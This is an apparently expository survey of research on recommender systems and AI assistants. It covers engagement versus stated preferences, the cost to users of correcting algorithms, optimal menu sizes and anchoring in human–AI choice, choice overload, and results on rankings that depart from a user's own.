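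Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable to the user. Suppose each item's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. The user does best at p = 0.5, where she looks at 6 items and gets a value of 6. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.9, when she looks at nearly 14 items and gets no value from them. A platform that maximises engagement helps her up to p = 0.5, but it can't tell from session lengths when to stop raising p.

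The platform can learn more from her decision to come back, because the reflective system makes that decision. In this model, though, returning shows only that she expects to be no worse off than if she stayed away. Kleinberg and colleagues also discuss how a platform could use small amounts of other data to learn what kind of content it has, and they use the model to study how many recommendations a platform should offer.

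The model assumes that only the reflective system's preferences are the user's own, although Armstrong and Mindermann say data can't settle this. It gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive system gets from the tail. Infante and colleagues would probably see the reflective system as the inner rational agent they criticise. Their objection seems minor for someone who regularly says she wishes she had stopped an hour earlier, but more serious for someone who has never complained.

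### What people click and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want the tweets that an engagement-based ranking picks for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users, who were mostly young and included a larger share of Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

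Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so by revealed preference they prefer the ranking. But users reported liking its tweets only slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and liking its political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17).

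These differences are mostly small, and the overall result suggests that clicks carry some information about what people say they want. The clearest mismatch is in politics, where people can react to a post that enrages them even though they didn't want to see it.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so when people say what they want, they apparently ask for less abuse of their own side rather than less abuse in general.

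Economists have long distrusted stated preferences for other reasons, since people may not act on what they say and may give the answer they think a researcher wants. The political result shows that a considered answer can also be as partisan as a click. A study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by engagement favoured the user's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may endorse political loyalty on reflection. Their feed also had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them included because they attracted engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't favour the reader's own side more than the other feeds did.

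Some clicks are better evidence of what a person wants than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants answered questions about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. People followed accounts that fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

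Likes and reposts matched people's values well. Replies matched them much less well, and among Democrats were slightly negatively related to them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this causally, and the data on reactions come from only 149 people. If they are right, these replies would be a good example of what Sen calls commitment. Someone who corrects strangers online may do it from duty, but the algorithm would treat her replies as a sign that she likes their posts.

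Any platform that ranks by behaviour has to decide what each kind of behaviour means. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that gives the predicted probability of a like a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10, and the item being clickbait −10. Each weight is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, whether or not the engineers see it that way. They can use more click data to check how well the formula predicts clicks, but not to establish that a share is worth ten likes to the user.

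### What it costs to correct the algorithm

Users could try to teach the algorithm by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In its model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a recommendation, but her impulsive system determines for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she lets one of those songs play, she will listen for a long time, and a service that maximises listening will keep recommending them.

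Call her reward from a distracting song r(a) and her reward from a calm one r(b), with r(b) the larger. To show what she wants, she has to refuse the distracting song and go without r(a) for one step. Suppose one refusal is enough, and she values a reward one step later at γ times its present value. Accepting gives her r(a) at every step from now on, and refusing gives her r(b) from the next step on. Refusing is better if γ × r(b) is greater than r(a). Shirali restates this in terms of how far ahead she effectively looks, 1 / (1 − γ), which must satisfy

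1 / (1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and distracting music 5, she needs to look more than two recommendations ahead. If distracting music is worth 8, she needs to look more than five ahead, and if it is worth 9, more than ten. A user who doesn't look that far ahead keeps accepting the tempting songs, and in effect the algorithm trains her. She needs to look this far ahead only when there are too few users like her to change the algorithm's default. With enough such users, even an impatient one can get calm music.

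The required horizon is longest when the two kinds of music are almost equally good, which is also when the listener loses least from a wrong recommendation. The loss hardly matters over a few songs, but small losses add up over years of daily use, and she may never find it worth the effort to stop them.

A button that says "not interested" makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If c is the cost of pressing it, and s is the time she spends on calm music as a share of the time she spends on distracting music, the required horizon falls to

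(r(b) − (s × r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

With rewards of 10 and 8, s = 0.5 and c = 1, it drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button lets her enjoy some of the distracting songs without the algorithm inferring the wrong preferences, so she gives up less to correct it. This assumes that c is small and that the service acts on the signal.

Shirali also assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Someone with noisy access to her preferences would sometimes refuse a song she would have liked. She would have to correct her own mistakes as well as the algorithm's, so the formula probably understates her burden.

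### Are preferences the wrong target?

Brown thinks that platforms frustrate what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or desires about what to want. A person may want to keep scrolling and also wish she didn't want to, but her clicks reflect only the first desire. Brown doesn't think that second-order desires always exist before someone looks for them. A lawyer may realise that she would rather be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Brown therefore favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions, so that users can work out what they want as well as report it.

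Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that an assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often for one particular context, so a preference expressed in one setting may be a poor guide in another. Matching preferences also has no clear meaning when they change or conflict. They would allow an assistant to learn a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For anything broader, they think the assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

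In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most of the papers use preferences in place of values, which they never define. The researchers trace this habit to revealed preference theory.

Standards for a good assistant would help with the bowl of chips. A considerate host doesn't refill it just because it is empty, and he doesn't need a theory of his guest's true utility to know he shouldn't. Standards help much less with choosing which of two films to recommend. An assistant that meets them all still has to learn what this particular person likes from her choices, her answers or both, and it has to assume something about how often those don't match what she likes.

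## How many options should an assistant offer?

An assistant on a film service can suggest one film, a row of five, or the whole catalogue. Suggesting one film more or less makes the choice for the viewer, while listing everything leaves the viewer to choose alone. Donahue and colleagues found that there is often a menu size in between that gives the viewer a better chance of ending up with the best item than either extreme, even when the assistant is no better a judge than the viewer. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

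### Two noisy rankings

The model has n items, of which x₁ is the best. The assistant draws a noisy ranking of all of them and shows the person the top k. She independently draws her own noisy ranking and picks whichever of those k items is highest in her ranking. Donahue and colleagues count it as a success only if she picks x₁.

Their main example is a doctor who must choose one of many labels for a medical record. The algorithm has learned from a vast number of records, while the doctor has talked to the patient, so they will often make different mistakes, but the same label is correct for both. Song and colleagues also study assistants whose central ranking differs from the person's. In the case discussed here, the assistant's errors scatter around the person's own true ranking.

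With three items and φ = 1 for both partners, each partner choosing alone picks x₁ 66.5% of the time. If the assistant shows two items, it leaves out the one it ranks last, so there are three possible menus.

| Menu | How often the assistant shows it | How often the person then picks x₁ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
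| x₂ and x₃ | 9.0% | never | 0% |

The last column adds up to a 69.3% chance that the person ends up with the best item, 2.8 points higher than either partner achieves alone. Her chance of ending up with the second-best item stays at 24.5%, and her chance of ending up with the worst falls from 9.0% to 6.2%.

That isn't a large gain, but it is about the largest possible at any φ with three items and equally accurate partners. Longer lists leave more room for improvement. With ten items and φ = 1, each partner alone finds the best item 63.2% of the time, and a menu of two raises this to 67.9%.

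### Why two equal partners always gain

Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair always does better than either partner alone when both partners follow the Mallows model with the same φ and the assistant shows exactly two items out of three or more.

The proof compares the pair with the assistant alone. In a good event, the pair picks x₁ but the assistant alone would not have. In a bad event, the assistant alone would have picked x₁ but the pair doesn't. A good event can happen because the person ranks x₁ first, or because the assistant drops every item that she wrongly ranks above x₁, which is how the map app helped Alice.

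Swapping x₁ in both rankings with the item the assistant ranked first turns every good event into a bad event, and each bad event comes from exactly one good event. There are therefore equally many of each, so two partners who were both guessing would gain nothing by working together. Any gain has to come from good events being more likely than the bad events they match.

For example, suppose the assistant ranks three items x₃, x₁, x₂ and the person ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃. The assistant offers x₃ and x₁, and she picks x₁. The assistant's ranking has two wrong pairs and hers has none. Swapping x₁ and x₃ in both rankings changes the assistant's to x₁, x₃, x₂ and the person's to x₃, x₂, x₁, so she now picks x₃. The two rankings now have four wrong pairs in total. At φ = 1, each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by about 2.7, so the good event is about 7.4 times as likely as the bad event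 it matches.

Most pairings are less lopsided. On a menu of two, a good event requires the assistant to have ranked x₁ second. The swap therefore corrects exactly one of the assistant's mistakes, which favours the bad event. But the swap also moves x₁ down the person's ranking, which adds at least one mistake there. Because φ is the same for both partners, at worst the two effects cancel.

In the three-item example, good and bad events cancel exactly on menus of x₁ and x₂, where each has a total probability of 13.1%. On menus of x₁ and x₃, good events have a probability of 5.6% and bad ones 2.8%. The whole gain comes from those menus, because the person seldom mistakes the worst item for the best.

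The proof uses little from the Mallows model except that rankings with more mistakes are less likely. Donahue and colleagues also simulated a random utility model with Gaussian errors and ten items, and the pair again did better whenever both partners were equally noisy.

### Longer menus

The theorem covers only menus of two, but for a short list we can work out the result for every menu size by going through the possible rankings. The results below are for five items, with φ = 1 for both partners.

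| Items shown (k) | Menu contains x₁ | Person picks x₁ when it is there | Pair picks x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 100% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

Adding a second item makes the menu much more likely to contain the best one. A fifth raises that probability by only about one percentage point, and every extra item gives the person another chance to choose a worse one. A menu of two is best here, but someone who chose much more accurately would do better with a longer menu.

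Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, studied how to choose the set of k options most likely to contain the strongest, given noisy evidence about which options are stronger. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also showed that when the evidence is noisy enough, intuitive methods give the best possible set.

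A curator who solved this problem would still have to consider how the person chooses. Alice's app, for example, helped her only by pairing her best route with one she never confuses with it.

### When the person starts from the assistant's order

So far, the person has ranked the items without seeing the assistant's ranking. But items on a screen usually appear in some order, and she may treat that order as a hint. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring by changing how they count her mistakes:

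distance = (1 − w) × d(true ranking, her ranking) + w × d(assistant's ranking, her ranking)

Again, d is the number of pairs in the opposite order, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the anchoring. When w = 0 she judges independently, and when w = 1 her ranking scatters around whatever the assistant drew, including any mistakes.

They prove that, in that extreme case, the pair does worse than the assistant alone at every menu size from two to n − 1, however accurate either partner is. With three items and φ = 1, the assistant puts x₁ first 66.5% of the time, and the person keeps it above the other item on the menu in 73.1% of those cases. The assistant puts x₁ second 24.5% of the time, and the person happens to reverse the order in 26.9% of those cases. The pair therefore picks x₁ 55.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the assistant alone. With five items, the pair finds the best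 one 52.8% of the time from a menu of two and 47.4% from a menu of four.

The model probably underestimates how well someone who trusts the assistant completely would do. She could take the first item and do as well as the assistant. In the model, she trusts the order but keeps misreading it, so she adds noise without adding information.

Partial anchoring is more realistic, and even a modest amount can eliminate the gain. In the three-item example, this happens when w reaches about 0.22. In Donahue and colleagues' simulations with five items, the pair could still benefit when w was fairly small or the menu was short. With stronger anchoring, the best menu could be a single item, which leaves the choice entirely to the assistant.

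A recommender's scores influence people's own ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments in which they altered the predicted ratings that people saw. The first two used television programmes. To allow for differences in taste, the researchers compared each person's rating with the system's original prediction for that person. People's ratings shifted towards the altered scores, in proportion to the size of the alteration.

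This is roughly what Donahue and colleagues assume in their random utility version of anchoring, where the assistant's order shifts the value a person sees in each item. The experiments don't give a value for w, though, because they measured ratings rather than choices from a menu. They do suggest that small errors in a score can do harm. If a service overrates a film by half a star, viewers will tend to overrate it a little too, and their ratings may then seem to confirm the service's score.

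A curator could reduce anchoring by hiding its scores and shuffling the menu. The person would lose any useful information in the order, but in this model she does better without it, because the menu already gives her much of the benefit of the curator's knowledge. Shuffling would not help if she and the curator relied on the same faulty source. For example, if a viewer and a film service both go by the same reviews, they will make the same mistakes even if she never sees the service's ranking.

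### When one partner is the better judge

If the partners differ in accuracy, it matters which of them picks last. Suppose that one has φ = 1 and the other φ = 2, with three items and a menu of two. The pair finds the best item 82.3% of the time if the person is the more accurate partner, but only 73.3% if the assistant is. (Donahue and colleagues state this result correctly in words, but the formula printed in their lemma has the two roles the wrong way round.)

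A better assistant mainly makes the menu more likely to contain x₁. Raising its φ from 1 to 2 increases that chance from 91.0% to 98.4%, and little further improvement is possible. The same increase in the person's φ raises her chance of choosing x₁ over x₂ from 73.1% to 88.1%.

Neither pair does as well as the partner with φ = 2 would alone (86.7%). A better judge gains from a worse partner only if the gap between them is fairly small. We can calculate the limit from Donahue and colleagues' inequalities for a weaker partner with φ = 1, who is right 66.5% of the time. A more accurate person gains from the assistant's help if her accuracy is below about 74.5%, but the pair beats a more accurate assistant only if the assistant's accuracy is below about 70.4%.

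If an assistant judged a person's tastes much better than she could, she would be less likely to get the best item from a menu of two than from a single recommendation. This conclusion depends on a strict measure of success, in which a good second choice and any pleasure she takes in choosing count for nothing. It also assumes that the menu has a fixed length. An assistant could instead recommend one item when it is confident and several when it isn't.

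### Experiments that confine people to a menu

Researchers have tested menus of varying length on tasks with known right answers. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for experts who have to label things, such as the object in a picture. A program called a classifier scores every possible label and chooses which ones to show. The expert has to pick from that list, called a prediction set.

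To decide how long the list should be, the designers run the classifier on examples whose right labels they already know and find a cut-off score that the right label reaches in, say, 95% of them. For each new picture, the system shows every label that reaches the cut-off, so the list contains the right one about 95% of the time. The list may contain only one label if that label scores far above the rest, and it is longer if several labels score well. A lower cut-off leaves out the right label less often but makes the lists longer and the expert's task harder.

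These first tests were simulations. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted pictures from 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In a strict version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list, while in a lenient version they could also select "Other" and name a label that wasn't on it.

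People did better in the strict version at every cut-off that gave competitive results. When the list contained the right label, they were also more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy pictures. The ranking model predicts that a short list helps, except for someone who rarely makes mistakes.

The option to leave the list made people less accurate, even though they could have ignored it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that people with this option have to judge when to trust the list. In the lenient version, people got fewer answers right when the list omitted the correct label than they got wrong when the list included it. Some of those wrong answers came from picking the wrong label on the list, so the difference in overall accuracy between the two versions is better evidence that leaving the list hurt accuracy.

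To find a good cut-off without testing each one separately, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right label from one list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contained it. A single answer can then show how that person would have done at half or more of the cut-offs the researchers are still considering. The assumption holds for anyone who chooses by one fixed ranking, since removing other items can't push their favourite down. It could fail for someone like Sen's polite guest, who takes an apple only if another one remains. When the researchers scrambled answers for all the pictures to break the assumption, their method still found a cut-off whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

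*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), by another research group, also reports evidence that people can make good use of such lists.

The approach also seems to work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a 10-by-10 grid of forest. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scores the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and the player can choose only tiles whose score is within about ε of the highest score. At ε = 0 the agent in effect decides, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile.

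Results were best with ε around 0.1. Players then earned 29.65% more reward than people playing alone and 2.31% more than the agent alone, although the agent was much better at the game than they were. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the first figure presumably means about 30% fewer tiles caught fire.

The 2.31% margin is small. Straitouri and colleagues tried many values of ε and seem to have measured the benefit on the same games they used to choose the best value, which would slightly inflate the result. But the difference was statistically significant, and they say that earlier prediction-set systems also beat both people and classifiers working alone.

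In the model with fixed menus, an assistant this much better than its partner would lose accuracy by offering her a choice. The result may differ here because these menus vary in length. People get a real choice mainly when the AI rates several options almost equally, so they can seldom overrule it when it is confident. They may also notice things that it misses. This suggests that a recommender should offer more options when it is less certain, rather than always offering the same number.

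Film recommendations are harder to test this way. An experimenter can check whether a picture shows a bear, but not which film a viewer would enjoy most, so it is much less clear how to find the best cut-off. A strict menu is also easier to defend when the person cares only about getting the right answer. Someone looking for a film may already have one in mind and would be annoyed if she couldn't search for it.

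### Can there be too much choice?

In the ranking model, a longer menu gives the person more items to confuse with the best one, but it doesn't make any two items harder to compare. If long menus also tire people or make them give up, the case for short ones is stronger. Psychologists call this choice overload, and they have argued for years about how common it is.

In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled experiments on choice overload. On average, many options did not reduce people's satisfaction or their motivation to choose. More choice even seemed to help people who already had clear preferences, especially when it came to eating. Chernev and two colleagues published a critical comment in the same journal issue, and the original three responded in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*.

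Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) later ran their own analysis and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult task, a complex set of options, uncertain preferences, and a wish to choose with little effort. Once they took these into account, they found that a larger assortment had a significant overall effect.

The two reviews reach opposite conclusions about the average person but nearly agree on how preferences matter. People can usually cope with a long menu if they know what they like, but are more likely to suffer from one if they don't. A film service might therefore show its full catalogue to a viewer who always returns to the same director, and only a handful of titles to one who rarely seems sure what she wants.

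Some evidence counts against this advice. The reference entry *Choice overload* cites work by Hadar and Sood suggesting that sellers should offer more choice where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks. The findings may not conflict if feeling ignorant about wine differs from being unsure what one likes. A novice might value a wide range for showing what exists.

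None of this research gives the best value of k. The usual experiment compares one small assortment with one large one, so it can't show which size in between works best. Chernev and colleagues found that earlier studies measured overload by people's satisfaction or confidence, their regret, whether they put off choosing, and whether they switched to something else. Someone could pick her best option more often from a short menu and still feel less satisfied because she wonders what the curator left out.

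A long menu can keep some people watching longer than they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the number of recommendations on screen as a design choice, like autoplay and enforced breaks, whose effect depends on the kind of content a platform has.

A simple extension of the two-system model shows how much the number of options can matter. Suppose a screen offers three items instead of one, each item independently appeals to the impulsive system with probability p, and one appealing item is enough to keep the user there. At p = 0.5, the chance that something appeals rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the average unwanted tail of a session grows from one item to seven. At p = 0.1, the chance rises from 10% to 27%, and the tail grows only from about 0.1 to 0.4 items.

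Three options also give the reflective system a better chance of finding something worth watching. When content is easy to put down, that benefit could easily outweigh such a short run of unwanted items, but a run of seven would be much harder to justify.

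## Should an assistant rank options as the person would?

A film service that agrees with a viewer about which film is best for her, but disagrees about all the others, can help her more than a service that shares her whole ranking. Song and colleagues prove this, at least for a service that makes some mistakes, has to show several films, and serves someone who cares far more about the best film than about the rest.

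### Six assistants compared

An assistant's central ranking is the order around which its noisy draws scatter. It is aligned if it matches the person's true ranking, and misaligned otherwise. The table compares the six possible central rankings of three items when the person and the assistant both follow the Mallows model with φ = 1 and the assistant shows the top two items in its draw. The percentages follow from formulas in Song and colleagues' appendix.

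| Assistant's central ranking | Menu contains x₁ | Person ends up with x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (aligned) | 91.0% | 69.3% |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 75.5% | 62.7% |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 33.5% | 25.5% |

A person choosing alone picks x₁ 66.5% of the time, so only the two assistants that put x₁ first help her. Both show x₁ equally often, but the aligned assistant usually pairs it with x₂, while the misaligned one usually pairs it with x₃. She picks x₁ 73.1% of the time when the alternative is x₂ and 84.4% of the time when it is x₃, because a poor alternative is easier to reject than a close one. This is also why Alice did better when the map app hid her second-best route.

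To prove this in general, Song and colleagues swap two items in an assistant's central ranking so that the worse one comes first. The person is then less likely to end up with the better item and at least as likely to end up with any other item, because every other item now competes more often with the worse of the two and less often with the better.

Their Theorem 1 follows directly. Swapping the two least valuable items helps her, because it can only make her more likely to get something better. The swap hurts her if the item that moved down is the most valuable.

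Theorem 2 covers the case where only the best item, x₁, has any value. Repeating the helpful swaps leads to the best central ranking, which puts x₁ first and the other items in the reverse of her order. The worst ranking keeps the other items in her order and puts x₁ last. If several items are equally good and the rest are worthless, the assistant should put the good ones first and reverse the rest.

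### What the person gives up

The misaligned assistant's 74.0% has a cost. Compared with the aligned assistant, it lowers her chance of ending up with the second-best item from 24.5% to 13.2%, and roughly doubles her chance of ending up with the worst, from 6.2% to 12.8%. Whether she gains overall depends on what the items are worth to her. With three items and a menu of two, we can work out exactly when the misaligned assistant is better:

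v₂ − v₃ < c × (v₁ − v₃)

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of the three items, and c depends only on the person's accuracy: c is 0.20 at φ = 0.5, 0.42 at φ = 1 and 0.75 at φ = 2. Whether she gains or loses doesn't depend on the assistant's accuracy, but the amount does.

At φ = 1, a viewer who values three films at 10, 2 and 0 does better with the misaligned assistant, while one who values them at 10, 8 and 0 does better with the aligned one. The diner who likes two soups almost equally and is allergic to a third dish should certainly prefer the aligned assistant.

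For longer lists, Song and colleagues give conditions that guarantee harm or benefit but leave some cases undecided. Suppose the assistant shows two items and swaps x_i with a worse item x_j that is Δ places lower in the person's ranking. Under the Mallows model, the swap hurts her if

v₁ − v_i ≤ (v_i − v_j) × exp(−φΔ) / (1 − exp(−φΔ))

(The printed lemma has Δ in place of v_i − v_j, but the proof requires the difference in value.) The condition tends to hold when x_i is nearly as good as the best item, which makes the left side small, or when the person is very noisy (small φ), which makes the right side large.

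Swapping two items in the assistant's ranking helps when another item is worth far more than both, the person is reasonably accurate, and the two items are far enough apart in her ranking. In Song and colleagues' example, a person with φ = 1 values four items at 100, 2, 1 and 1. The example compares an aligned assistant with one that swaps x₂ and x₃. Each assistant shows two of the top three items in its central ranking, most often the top two.

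A menu of x₁ and x₂ is worth 73.6 to her on average, and a menu of x₁ and x₃ is worth 84.6. The example doesn't specify how often each assistant shows its top two items. If each does so 80% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two menus, she gets 67.5 from the aligned assistant and 75.2 from the misaligned one, compared with 65.0 when she chooses alone. At 50%, the misaligned assistant is still better for her than the aligned one, but both leave her worse off than choosing alone. The theorems compare assistants only with each other, so a person can prefer the misaligned assistant to the aligned one and still do better choosing alone.

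The trade-off is easier to see in the Plackett–Luce model, where her errors depend on value. Suppose the menu contains the best item and one that is worth x less. Her expected loss is the cost of a mistake times its probability:

x / (1 + exp(x/β))

When a person chooses between the best item and another one, she often picks the other item if it is almost as good, but loses little by doing so, and she rarely picks it if it is much worse. Her average loss is largest when the other item is about 1.28β worse than the best. If three items are worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, she loses 0.27 on average when the aligned assistant offers the best and second items, and 0.24 when the misaligned assistant offers the best and third, so the misaligned assistant is slightly better. If the second item is worth 1.8 instead, her average loss with the aligned assistant falls to 0.09, which makes it much better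 than the misaligned one.

This model also shows how much Theorem 2 depends on the Mallows model. If only the best item has value, a person who chooses according to the Plackett–Luce model finds all the worthless items equally easy to reject, so their order makes no difference. The reversed ranking helps only if she is more likely to mistake some worthless items for the best one than others. That is plausible when, for example, a slow road looks like a shortcut, but an assistant usually couldn't infer from a person's ranking of worthless items which ones look tempting.

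### When a single recommendation is better

An assistant that is certain which item is best should show only that item, because the person then gets it every time. If the assistant also had to show x₃, the person would get the best item only 84.4% of the time.

A misaligned menu can therefore be the best choice only when the assistant is fallible. At φ = 1, a single recommendation from an assistant that puts x₁ first is right 66.5% of the time, so the 74.0% is an improvement. An assistant should show two items instead of one when its accuracy is below a certain threshold, and for a person with φ = 1, reversing the lower items also raises that threshold from about 70.4% to about 79.5%.

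It is less clear how someone would build such an assistant. Song and colleagues imagine a designer who sets the central ranking through the training objective and the noise through the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. But a designer who knew the person's true ranking could simply recommend its top option, x₁.

A designer with only a noisy estimate of the person's ranking can't get the same benefit by reversing the lower part of it. Suppose an assistant draws a ranking around the true one and shows the first and last of its three items. It leaves out x₁ whenever x₁ is in the middle, which happens 24.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% if it showed the top two. The person ends up with x₁ in 61.0% of cases, less often than she would alone. The theorem seems more useful for choosing between existing assistants than for building one.

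Song and colleagues suggest that users might sometimes want less personalisation, for example by browsing in incognito mode. This seems like poor advice in most cases, because a less personalised service would probably change its first suggestion as well as its last. If an assistant's central ranking were random, the person would end up with x₁ 52.5% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less often than if they chose alone.

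"Misaligned" here also describes only the order of items, not a difference in goals. In the setting of Theorem 2, a designer who cared only about the person getting x₁ would choose the best misaligned ranking. An assistant that wanted to keep x₁ from the person would put it last, and the person would then get it about a quarter of the time. So the result is not a reason to want an assistant with different aims.

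It does suggest that an assistant needs to know how a person makes mistakes as well as what she wants. Dieckow and Murena (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* about assistants whose suggestions the user may accept or reject. They find that merely suggesting the best actions for a task can leave people worse off than no help, and they build an assistant that estimates when a user will accept a suggestion and what she will do if she rejects it. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, faulting alignment methods for trying to emulate people from a fixed picture of their preferences.

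Some kinds of agreement do help. Song and colleagues cite work on prediction tasks in which people made better decisions when the algorithm's confidence matched their own. But those tasks have an objectively right answer, and matching a person's confidence is different from matching how she ranks options.

### One assistant for many people

A service that can't tell its users apart has to give all of them the same menus. Song and colleagues divide the users into types with different true rankings. If p_i is the share of type i, total welfare is the sum over types of

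p_i × (average value that type i gets with the assistant)

An assistant with no noise can provably always achieve the highest possible total welfare. A noisy assistant shows different menus at different times, so its welfare is an average over those menus, which can't exceed the welfare from the best single menu. But removing an assistant's noise is only guaranteed to help if its central ranking, the one the noise varies around, is also the best one. If an assistant always shows two items that hardly anybody likes, some noise would improve it.

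Finding the best menu is NP-hard, even when each person cares only about her favourite. To see why, suppose everyone has a different favourite, and two people are linked if each easily confuses the other's favourite with her own. The ideal menu contains the favourites of k people with no links between them, and finding such a group in a large network is a classic NP-hard problem.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. Song and colleagues formulate the problem for standard optimisation software, which solved every test case within 175 seconds, including one with 20 items and 720 types of people. Short menus also leave few possibilities to check, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three items from 100.

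The more serious problem is that maximising total welfare can leave some people worse off. If 99% of users share one ranking and 1% have a completely different one, the assistant that maximises welfare serves the 99%, and the others might do better without it. Song and colleagues therefore also study uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the assistant than alone.

### When uplift requires randomness

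With a fixed menu, uplift may be impossible. Song and colleagues show this with three types of people, each with a different favourite, and an assistant that can show only two items. Suppose there are 20 items, the types are equally common, and everyone chooses almost at random. The table shows how often each type gets her favourite.

| What the assistant shows | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
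|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (people choose alone) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always x₁ and x₂ | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two items from a noisy ranking, with exp(−φ) = 0.5 | 37.5% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| x₁ and x₂, x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃, equally often | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The noisy ranking achieves uplift but lowers the average by six points because it sometimes shows items that are nobody's favourite. Choosing at random among the three useful pairs avoids that loss. Uplift may therefore need randomness, but Mallows noise can lower the average unnecessarily.

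Song and colleagues expect a little noise to do less harm in many real cases, because someone who wants a rarely shown item will usually pick it when it appears, and everyone else will usually ignore it. That requires people to be fairly accurate, unlike those in the table, who choose almost at random. Song and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot should use a lower temperature where opinions are more diverse, but their own argument seems to support a higher one.

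The last row of the table needs no randomness, because the menu has room for every type's favourite. Song and colleagues prove that showing exactly these favourites benefits everyone whenever people care only about their favourites and at least one item is nobody's favourite. Each person then has fewer wrong items to choose from. This menu also gives the highest total welfare of any noiseless assistant that achieves uplift. In general, though, deciding whether any assistant could achieve uplift is NP-hard.

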